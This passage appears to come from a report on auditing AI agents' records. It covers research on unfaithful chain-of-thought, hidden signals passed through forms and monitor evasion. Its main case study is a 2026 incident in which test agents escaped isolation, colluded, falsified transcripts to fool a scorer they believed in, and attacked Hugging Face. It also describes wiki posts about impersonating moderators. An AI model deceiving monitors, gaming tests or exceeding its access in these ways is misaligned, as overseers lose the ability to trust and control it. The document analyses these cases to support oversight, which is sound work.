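Or the agent may shape the record to please the auditor. If the hospital chain tells its agents not to rely on what sellers say, North may cite only the trial bid as evidence, even though the message led it to raise its bid by 20 dollars. An agent whose developer rewards it for records that auditors approve will learn to write them, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone. More generally, training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its reasons.

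### Hints that models use but don't mention

Researchers often test faithfulness with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{switches in which the model mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

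If a hint changes 40 answers and the model mentions it in 12 of those cases, the score is 30%.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tried this on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The chains of thought often didn't mention hints that had changed the models' answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) found the same problem across several families of models, though some were much worse than others. Every family was less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking rules. If the same is true of purchasing agents, North might be more likely to disclose that it saw a rival's leaked bid than that it followed the selling agent's suggestion.

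A model may also mention a hint in its reasoning and then leave it out of its answer. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged hints 99.3% of the time in its reasoning and 79.9% of the time in its answers. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 95.5% and 72.5%, and the other models were less consistent than these two. A record that an agent files for an auditor is more like an answer than private reasoning, so the auditor should also ask for the reasoning if the developer makes it available. These percentages are rough because they come from a keyword search, which could also count a model that mentioned a hint only to dismiss it. *Lie to Me* reports that faithfulness scores depend considerably on the classifier, although the ranking of the models doesn't.

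Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that written reasoning is still worth monitoring. They said a model's reasoning in human language may reveal an intention to misbehave, but warned that this opportunity is fragile and that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed.

The newest models seem to support the warning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. It also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A compulsory record would exist even if a model wrote little voluntarily. But a model that can work out its bid without writing anything needs the record less,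 so we have less reason to expect its bid to depend on the record.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports more hopeful results. Training models specifically to make their reasoning more useful to a monitor worked in a range of settings and also made the reasoning more faithful. The paper leaves open how well the gains would survive further training or a model that tried to evade the monitor. It also distinguishes between reasoning that leaves out what a monitor needs, reasoning that contains it in a form nobody can follow, and clear reasoning that the monitor misjudges. A form with fixed fields mostly helps with the second problem. It can't make North mention the selling agent's message, and an "Evidence" field that cites only the trial bid will look complete.

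### What agents say about opponents and what they play

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared models' beliefs about opponents with their moves. In the simplest of their games, a model and an opponent each chose A or B in every round. The prompt listed the payoffs and all the earlier moves, and the model had to infer how often the opponent would play each action. The researchers obtained the model's estimate in two ways. They asked for it in words, and they trained a probe to read it from the network's activity just before the model moved. They then worked out the best reply to each estimate:

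$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{a'} b(a')\,u(a,a')$$

Here b(a′) is the estimated probability that the opponent plays a′, and u(a, a′) is the model's score when it plays a against a′. Suppose that A scores 4 points against A and 8 against B, while B scores 6 against either. If the model estimates a 70% chance that its opponent will play A, its expected score is 5.2 points for A and 6 for B, so it should play B.

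In about 95% of games, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. On a scale from random play (0%) to perfect play (100%), Llama 3.1 70B scored only 34.4%. If random play earned 5 points a round and perfect play earned 7, Llama would earn about 5.7, and a player that acted on Llama's internal estimate would earn about 6.95. Acting on the estimates that models gave in words would also have produced better play than the models' own.

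Some of the trouble came from a bias toward the letter A, which had nothing to do with the opponent. When A was the best reply, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they were much less decisive when the best reply was B. When the researchers changed the labels, the bias followed the letter. An entry about an opponent's goals would not reveal this kind of cause.

Sobotka and colleagues also used a poker game and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word. Across the three games, the internal estimates were more accurate than the verbal ones in four of five comparisons. The exception was a comparison in which the researchers had to use a cruder method to read the network. As with Mixtral's written predictions in rock-paper-scissors, an agent's record may contain the less accurate of its two estimates. Both kinds of estimate also strayed further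 from good Bayesian updating as play went on, which is a reason to distrust entries from late in a long negotiation.

An agent may even play well with mistaken beliefs about its opponent, as DeepSeek's model did in rock-paper-scissors. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tracked what a model wrote about its opponent's strategy while it decided whether to cooperate or defect. Against an opponent that moved at random, the model identified the strategy only 26% of the time but had an 87% chance of choosing the best action, because constant defection is safe when a player is unsure. Beliefs mattered more against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The model misidentified this strategy in almost half of the rounds, but when it got the strategy right, it learned to cooperate. Beliefs and moves were correlated across most of the games,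 either because the beliefs drove the moves or because the same evidence drove both.

The link between stated beliefs and moves varies between models, too. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) asked models for their beliefs in a separate prompt after each move, without showing them the move, so they couldn't tailor the belief to fit it. In situations where the models' moves responded to the state of the game, Qwen's and Mistral's moves matched their stated beliefs 19 and 17 percentage points more often than chance, while OLMo's matched slightly less often than chance. The test may slightly understate the match for all three, because the belief prompt told the model to assume an opponent that nobody could exploit, while the move prompt did not describe the opponent.

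Most of these are open models much less capable than the best ones. When Sobotka and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three. A purchasing agent has many more than three possible bids.

How the agent got the belief also seems to matter. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) assigned agents an attitude before they divided a sum of money with a partner. Agents assigned a belief in fairness opened with a fair offer in 848 of 900 games, greedy agents opened greedily in 896 of 899, and selfless agents were generous in 740 of 899. By contrast, *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) found systematic inconsistencies between how models said people would behave in a game of trust and how the models then acted when role-playing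 those people. That paper tested models without extended reasoning and suggested that reasoning models might do better. An assigned attitude works rather like an instruction, so the first paper's result is weak evidence that North would follow a belief it had formed for itself.

A vendor might try to reassure the auditor by asking North's model how it would behave in a hypothetical auction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers lack construct validity. A questionnaire describes a situation in a few sentences, states the important facts and offers a choice of answers. An agent has to find those facts among emails, files and chat messages, and then act through tools over many steps. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open, but the vendor should have to show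 that the answers match the model's behavior in real auctions.

### Finding the model inside the network

If the record may be misleading, an auditor with access to the agent's network can search it for the agent's view of its rivals. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* was an early attempt at this. It used stories such as one about a barista whose colleague secretly swaps the oat milk in her jug for almond milk. The researchers trained probes on each of Mistral-7B's attention heads, the components that move information between words. Most heads revealed nothing about what the character believed, but probes on some heads in the middle layers identified it with more than 80% accuracy.

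The researchers then shifted the network's activity in the direction associated with a character holding a false belief. Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while a shift in a random direction left it at 33%. Its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%, so some of the gain may have come from the model becoming more likely to treat any character as mistaken. But the share of stories where it answered both kinds of question correctly rose from 31% to 58%, which that tendency alone would not explain.

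*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model arrives at such an answer. In its stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob pours beer, Carla then pours coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes her cup contains. According to the paper, the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. When it processes the question, it uses these labels to determine that it needs the second drink, and only then looks back to retrieve the word "coffee".

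The researchers tested this by copying Llama-3-70B's activity on one story into its processing of another. In the story they copied from, Carla came first and poured tea, so the answer was "tea", the first drink. When they copied activity from a late layer, the model answered "tea" to the original question in all 80 cases, because by that layer it had already fetched the word. When they copied activity from certain earlier layers, it consistently answered "beer". Beer is the first drink in the original story, though it is not the right answer for either story, as the theory predicts if the copied activity meant "fetch the first drink".

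This is far better evidence than a probe can provide, because the researchers predicted a strange answer and got it. But they used only simple stories that the model already answered questions about correctly, and nobody in the stories was bidding against the model. A similar study of North would need a theory of how North represents rivals, and developing one would take a lot of work for every new model.

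An auditor would much prefer a tool that simply described North's internal activity in words. Anthropic published one in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One turns a list of activation values h into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the list from that description alone. The better the rebuilt list ĥ matches the original, the higher the reward. They report the match as

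$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^{2}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^{2}}$$

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the description was no more use than knowing the average, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The trained tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked them in other ways. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". Before the model began the second line, the tool's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, then converted the difference between the two descriptions into an adjustment to the network's activity. When the adjustment was strong enough, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

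The descriptions also contain invented details. Given a text about a dynasty, the tool might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. If the tool repeatedly described North as thinking about a partner, the auditor should investigate, but a single mention of Clinic could be invented.

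Anthropic used the tool when it audited Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the worry about written reasoning had made it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that directly inspect a model's internal activity. But a hospital chain that rents its model can't run such monitors itself.

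### Editing the record

An auditor can run an easier test, without access to the network, by editing the record, rerunning the agent, and checking whether its action changes as the edit implies. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a similar test on models' reasoning. The researchers inserted a passage telling the model to leave out an obvious item, such as Einstein, and gave either an outrageous reason or a plausible one. As the title indicates, the inserted passages shaped the models' outputs, but the models didn't disclose this. So asking a model afterwards is a poor way to find out whether text in its reasoning affected its output.

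Suppose the hospital chain's instructions tell its agents to withdraw from any auction in which they would be bidding against each other. North wrote that bidder 17 wanted the gloves "for a competing hospital". The auditor restores the run to the moment after North wrote this entry and before it bid, with the same model, prompt and messages. The auditor then changes "a competing hospital" to "our own hospital chain" in the entry and records the prediction that North will withdraw.

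One rerun isn't enough, because language models vary from run to run. The auditor therefore runs North 50 times with the original entry and 50 times with the edited one. Another 50 runs use a harmless change, "a rival hospital", to check that North isn't just reacting to any alteration. The results might look like this:

| Entry on bidder 17 | Withdrawals if North uses the entry | Withdrawals if it doesn't |
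|---|---|---|
| "a competing hospital" | 1 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| "a rival hospital" | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| "our own hospital chain" | 42 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

In the middle column, the edit raises the withdrawal rate from 2% to 84%, so the entry affects what North does. The null result in the right-hand column is harder to interpret. North may have ignored the entry. It may also have found the old view elsewhere, such as in its earlier, unedited reasoning, where it called bidder 17 a competitor. Or it may have believed the edited entry but failed to follow the instruction to withdraw, which would be a failure of functional theory of mind.

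The auditor can separate these explanations with two more sets of runs. In one, the auditor makes the same edit everywhere the old view appears. In the other, the wholesaler tells North in a message that bidder 17 belongs to North's chain. If North withdraws when the wholesaler tells it this but not when the information is only in its record, it can act on the information but isn't taking it from the record. If it bids in both cases, the problem is how North follows instructions, and the test has shown little about the record.

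The auditor also has to choose an edit that should change the player's action. If a player always defects against both opponents that play randomly and opponents that always defect, swapping one description for the other won't change what it does, however carefully the player reads its notes.

A convincing null result means that the auditor shouldn't use the entry to explain the bid. It doesn't prove that North had no view of bidder 17 or that the entry was false. The entry could still be an honest account of what North would say if asked, and that may be useful for checking another agent's record.

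A positive result can also mislead. Sobotka and colleagues found that models' moves responded much more strongly to a belief written into the prompt than to the same belief in the network. If North originally bid first and filled in its form afterwards, an auditor who shows it the edited form before it bids is testing a different agent. The form has to stay at its original place in the sequence. If it came after the bid, no edit to it could have changed the bid, so the auditor doesn't need to do 150 reruns.

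### Records that bind and records that only log

The operator can decide much of this in advance through the design of the harness.

| Design | What the agent has in front of it when it bids | What an edit to the record can do |
|---|---|---|
| Logged after the bid | Everything except the record | Nothing |
| Shown before the bid | Everything, including the record | Change the bid if the agent uses the record |
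| Binding | Only the record and its own budget and instructions | Change the bid, unless the agent would bid the same anyway |

In a binding design, one call to the model reads the trial bids and messages and writes the entry. A separate call, which never sees them, chooses the bid from the entry. This applies the idea behind concept bottlenecks to written text, so the selling agent's message can raise North's bid to 82 only through text in the entry that the auditor can read.

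The operator could go further and replace the second call with a program that calculates the best reply to the stated belief. Sobotka and colleagues used such a program to measure how much their models were losing, and in their simple games it beat the models' own play. A program would also have no bias toward the letter A. But it requires the payoff of every combination of actions, which is available in a two-by-two game but not in a glove market. When Sobotka and colleagues instead put the internal estimates into the prompt and let the model choose, the moves changed a lot but the payoffs didn't reliably improve. A binding record may therefore make an agent easier to audit without making it better at buying gloves, and the agent will probably get worse if the form omits something important.

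A binding record can also be false. If North has agreed to stay out of Clinic's way, the first call can write that bidder demand is weak and that 50 should be enough, and the second call, which has no information about the agreement, will bid 50. The record is still more useful to the auditor than a log, where North could have written anything. The false statement has to produce the bid, so it has to be about something that affects bidding, such as demand, and the auditor can compare it with the trial bids.

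The first call might also pass hidden instructions through the form. A confidence of 0.50 could be a private signal to bid $50, particularly if both calls use the same model. Fixed choices such as "low", "medium" and "high" make this harder than numbers or free text do. The auditor can use the editing test to look for such a signal, by changing the confidence from 0.50 to 0.52 and checking whether the bid rises by two dollars.

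## Incidents in which AI agents worked together without permission

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents and had meant to keep each one isolated. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike most of the colluders in laboratory experiments, nobody had told them to collude. The agents also wrote a great deal about one another, although no rule required them to.

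We know an unusual amount about this case because OpenAI let three outsiders read the agents' private reasoning as well as their messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three found. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time.

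### How isolated agents found each other

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent had to exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed when they looked for help on their message board.

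The agents could all download software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of other agents' downloads there. On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It reasoned that "other agents may solve same or related tasks" and left a request for help in the store, where others could see it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, the total was more than 70,000 messages and files.

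The agent that founded the board had a model of agents it had never encountered. In May, an agent that needed a missing file reasoned that another agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note asking for it. Other agents found such notes and inferred that they were not alone. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official messaging tool, and it thinks they carried this habit over to settings where the tool was switched off.

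### What the agents wrote about one another

Agents often named themselves after their tasks, which helped them recognise others with the same task, which they called "exact duplicates". About ten hours after the board began, a newcomer announced that it had the founder's task and a much larger computing budget. The founder reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and sent it a file of notes.

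The newcomer became the board's main coordinator. It complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these assignments made up about a tenth of all those on the board while the newcomer was active. Many recipients then passed work on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originally came from the coordinator.

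Some of this work could ruin an agent's chance of passing the test, so the coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into volunteering. One agent agreed to a risky experiment, reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." The first sentence of that reasoning is a first-order belief, meaning a belief about what another agent thinks. When the volunteer later tried to put the experiment off by two hours, another agent replied that the volunteer had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others, and added "please honor commit". The volunteer seems to have given in, although the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

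Agents also judged one another's motives. One found that somebody had changed a file it was relying on and blamed an agent that was either reckless or malicious. Another inferred that a peer was probably behind malicious files on Hugging Face and decided to avoid them. Its correct model of the peer's goal led it to refuse, but this was very rare. A more typical agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

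All of these judgements depended on knowing who had written what, but anyone could post under any name. One agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. On 13 July, agents started adding cryptographic signatures to important messages, and 19 agents signed 429 messages that day. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

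Even with a deliberately strict search, the investigators found nearly 25,000 messages that one agent had addressed to another, so an auditor would have had plenty of material. The agents recorded who their peers were and what those peers wanted and could offer, but in thousands of improvised formats, often in the middle of very long passages of reasoning.

### An examiner that did not exist

The most important belief on the board was that an AI scorer would read the agents' transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. The agents had concluded this from the paper that introduced ExploitGym, but OpenAI used no such scorer. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents could have received full marks by submitting these flags.

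Agents called themselves "poisoned" if their transcripts already contained a flag they had obtained by cheating. They looked for ways to make a cheat look honest by changing the transcript, the scoring process or the program they had to break into. The investigators believe this work made up most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face.

The same belief led to the attack, because agents hoped to find information about the scorer there. The investigators had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

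| Motive | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning a favour | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, but the gap between the first and last rows is too large for a few mistakes to explain. Agents often said they wanted to help "the collective", but most of those that joined the attack also hoped to learn something that would help them pass.

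The false belief about the scorer was only part of the problem, because the agents also wanted to pass an impossible test. If they had known the truth, they might have submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone, but OpenAI would then have received inflated scores for its models' hacking ability.

An auditor also could not have discovered the error by checking whether the agents agreed. Hundreds of them shared the belief, but they had read the same paper and one another's messages, and most were copies of the same model, so their agreement was one piece of evidence repeated many times. The auditor would have needed to ask whoever ran the test.

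The founder was also wrong about how the board began. The other agents had mostly found the founder's messages and answered them, but the investigators paraphrased its reasoning as excitement that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time and were a collective. It was not entirely wrong, since a different group had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier without its knowledge. But an auditor who relied on the founder's account would have concluded that the main board had no founder.

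### Falsified transcripts, and too many to read

At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering what their transcripts recorded, because they expected a scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had succeeded in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, which gave a partly false record of what the agent had done. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have returned the word "REAL" and appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". They found no agent that had used the technique to hide something important, but a more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

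OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but the investigators say the false outputs appeared in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. An auditor should probably assume that an agent that can run code near its own logging system may be able to change the log.

The agents showed almost no interest in falsifying their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it too. One wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The investigators don't know why the agents thought this. The agents discussed their plans to deceive the scorer quite openly, which made their reasoning much more useful as evidence. Still, written reasoning may not match what produced an action, and most of the published examples are paraphrases because OpenAI allowed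 only thirty direct quotations.

The amount of material was at least as serious an obstacle as falsification. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them file fragments. They worked at OpenAI for six days and used about $400,000 in computing credits (roughly $300 per transcript), which is more than most hospital chains would spend to find out why they had overpaid for gloves.

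Even with these resources, the investigators changed their minds about basic facts. They first thought a word that appeared in many messages was the name of a project phase, but learned on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually the coordinator. The roughly 285 transcripts they had on their second visit covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. An earlier search for deception missed the falsified records, which they discovered only on the third visit, when they had nearly all the transcripts.

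No person could have read everything, so the investigators gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These AI analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They also often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and a summary written that way could easily describe "tricked the scorer" as "worked around a strict scorer". In one case, an agent used stolen login details to submit malicious code to Hugging Face and labelled it as routine diagnostics, but the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.

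GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, though it ran only about 5% of the agents. The rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The investigators didn't notice their analysts lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have caught a lie. An auditor would do better to use a different model from the one under investigation, and to have people check a random sample of its conclusions against the original transcripts.

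### Eighteen thousand posts and no reasoning

In September 2026, Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which describes a similar case in which they could read only the agents' posts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents left 18,000 messages on a German wiki over six weeks, under 3,700 names. Von Arx and colleagues' best guess was that the agents were taking a timed test that required them to look up information online, and that they were allowed to read websites but not write on them. The researchers also had to guess who owned the agents until OpenAI confirmed that it did.

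These agents also wrote about their peers. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* quotes a post addressed to any agent working on the same series of questions: "If you are ahead on the same sequence, please append later states here." The agent that wrote it evidently assumed that others had the same task, that some were further along, and that they would be willing to help. It also asked agents with a different sequence to say so, so it had allowed for being wrong about the shared task. In another post, the writer hoped for replies from an "ahead cohort".

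Posts like these show what an agent wanted its readers to do, but they show much less about why it behaved that way. Ars Technica reports that some posts shared possible ways to impersonate the wiki's moderators. The writers may have expected the moderators to delete their messages and wanted to prevent it, or they may just have wanted an account with more permissions, without thinking about the moderators. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could look for the answer in the agents' reasoning, but Von Arx and colleagues could not.

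According to Ars Technica, agents called their group a "swarm" in three posts. Three posts among 18,000 messages are very little evidence that they thought of themselves as one. The 3,700 names also don't show how many agents there were, because one agent could have used several names. Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether a name on the other board always referred to the same agent, and became more confident only when they could trace messages to the transcripts.

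Von Arx and colleagues had also found only one of the places where these agents met. Within days, independent researchers identified at least 12 more websites, according to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). A day later, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) described volunteers who were still finding new ones. An auditor who has only public posts can't tell how many meeting places remain undiscovered.

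### What a required record would have added

Suppose OpenAI's harness had required every agent in the ExploitGym tests to file an entry like North's whenever its next action depended on another agent. The simplest benefit would have been an early warning that the isolation had failed. An isolated agent should have nothing to file, so a program could have raised the alarm at the first entry without interpreting its text. If the founder had reported honestly, its entry would have said that other agents might have the same task and that it planned to ask them for help. The founder posted its first request more than two days before agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers.

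A monitor that reads agents' reasoning might have done the same job as the record. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The record would have been easier to check, because seeing whether it is blank takes almost no work, unlike reading millions of words of reasoning. This advantage is smaller in a market, where agents are supposed to deal with one another and every record will have something in it.

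A standard form would also have made the false belief about the scorer easier to question. A typical entry might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Other agent | The ExploitGym scorer |
| Supposed goal | Pass only agents that used the intended weakness |
| Supposed beliefs | Will believe what the transcript shows |
| Evidence | The ExploitGym paper; messages from other agents |
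| Confidence | 0.9 |
| Action that follows | Look for a way to change the transcript |

An auditor could have sorted thousands of such entries by the "Evidence" field and found that no agent had ever seen the scorer read a transcript. The last row would have been more urgent than the mistake. The auditor could also have compared the founder's account of how the board began with the entries of the agents that joined it, many of which would have cited the founder's messages. If the harness had filled in each agent's identity, this comparison would not have relied on names that anyone could copy.

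All of this assumes that the agents would have made honest entries, and the incident gives reason to doubt that. The agents tried to falsify the part of the transcript they thought the scorer would read, and left alone the part they thought it would ignore. They would have known that somebody would read a compulsory record, so they might well have filed innocent entries while they discussed the real plan in their reasoning or on the board. Operators should therefore store the record where agents can't change it, and should not treat it as a replacement for the reasoning, because a difference between the two could be the most useful thing an auditor finds.

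A badly designed rule could also have made the volume problem worse. If each of the 1,200 agents had kept one entry on every other agent, they would have produced about 1.4 million entries, more than the 1.2 million messages on the board. Requiring an entry only when another agent affects the next action would have reduced this number greatly, though the coordinator alone would still have filed hundreds. Standard fields would at least let a program sort the entries by agent, goal or action. The investigators had to use AI models to infer such information from the messages, and found the results unreliable for some categories.

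A record could have supplied much of what the wiki agents' posts lacked, such as a link from each post to a particular run and a statement of what the agent expected the moderators to do. It would also have covered every website, because the harness would attach it to the agent rather than to a website. This coverage would become more valuable if more capable agents increasingly create their own ways to communicate, as Clark (2026) predicts in *Import AI 472*. But the records would have belonged to OpenAI, so they would have helped Von Arx and colleagues only if the rule also gave outsiders a right to see them.

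A record might have given agents a way to report what they saw. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it tried. Some agents saw no easy way to report, and a form that automatically goes to an auditor would solve that problem. Others thought that reporting was not their task. The form might help with this too if the instructions said clearly that reporting was part of the task, but many agents were taking part in the activity they would have had to report.

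Somebody would also have had to act on the records. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software store as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI rebuilt the store and removed the access that agents had exploited. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the messages between agents meant, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The founder of the new message board posted its request for help the next day.

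## Pricing algorithms and competition law

Investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face because the agents wrote to one another, but pricing programs may keep prices high without communicating. Competition regulators were worried about this well before anyone used language models to set prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites research that found that more than a third of the sellers in a sample of best-selling Amazon products had automated their prices by 2015. The paper itself examines whether such programs could learn to collude without being told to.

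### Programs that learned to punish

Calvano and colleagues simulated a market with two firms, each of which let a program choose its price from 15 options. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table with a row for every pair of prices the firms might have charged in the last period and a column for every price it could charge now, which made 3,375 cells. A cell held an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program updated one cell:

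$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\pi + \delta \max Q_{\text{next}}\big)$$

Here π is the profit just earned, max Q_next is the highest estimate in the program's new row, δ is the weight on future profit, and α is the learning rate. Suppose a cell holds 80, the profit is 5, and the highest estimate in the new row is 90. With δ = 0.95 and α = 0.15, the cell rises to about 81.6.

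The programs started by choosing at random and experimented less over time. They were given no information about the market and could not communicate. The only thing their tables recorded about the rival was its last price, not its goals or beliefs.

The researchers measured collusion by the profit gain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

where π̄ is the average profit the firms ended up with, πᴺ is the profit under competition and πᴹ is the profit if they priced like a single monopolist. A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the case the researchers studied most closely it was 85%, and it fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

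High prices alone don't prove collusion, because badly trained programs might also overcharge. So the researchers took control of one program and made it cut its price for a single period. In a typical case, both firms had settled on a price of 1.78, with a cost of 1. The other program then cut its price to about 1.54, whether the first cut was large or tiny. Prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods, and the firm that cut first lost 3% to 4% of its long-run profit on average. When the researchers made the programs short-sighted or removed their memory, so that punishment could not work, most of the profit gain disappeared.

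Not everyone accepts this interpretation. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites one study that found too little evidence that these programs systematically learn collusive strategies, and another in which too little experimentation could explain prices that looked collusive. The programs also learned very slowly, needing about 850,000 periods to settle under mid-range settings. If they set a new price every week, like the glove wholesalers' agents Mill and Harbour, settling would take more than 16,000 years.

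Still, the experiment is a serious problem for an audit that looks for stated intentions. Calvano and colleagues write that the programs "leave no trace whatever of concerted action". If Mill were a Q-learning program, its auditor would find a table of expected profits. Any entry about Harbour's "supposed goal" would have to come from a separate program that had no part in setting the price.

The auditor could learn more by forcing a price cut and watching the response. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand pricing programs from firms and test them in a simulated market. The choice of opponent would matter, because when the researchers paired their trained programs with new opponents, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before recovering. A brief test of Mill against an unfamiliar program might therefore produce fairly competitive prices, so the auditor should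 test it against Harbour's actual program if possible.

### Sellers that write plans

Language models don't need the long training, and they leave more text to examine. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market for 300 periods per run. Before setting each price, an agent read up to 100 past periods of prices and its own sales and profits, along with the plans and insights it had written down earlier.

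The instructions always made long-run profit the top priority and never mentioned collusion. One version also told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged riskier experiments and stated that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. The version that stressed profitability led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and to profits close to a monopolist's. The version that mentioned undercutting led to an average price of 1.69, and its profits work out at about 55% on Calvano's scale.

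When the researchers asked agents with the first version whether undercutting would increase sales, they said yes every time, so the difference in prices did not come from what the agents knew. A regulator would find it hard to write a rule about instructions when a sentence this innocent can change prices so much. Even an instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make collusion less attractive, left prices almost unchanged and made agents write about price wars more often.

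Newer models also set prices above the competitive level. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instruction that stressed profitability. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit was about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Their 2025 follow-up found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

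The agents' written plans partly explain their pricing. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of those 221 came from agents given the instruction that led to higher prices.

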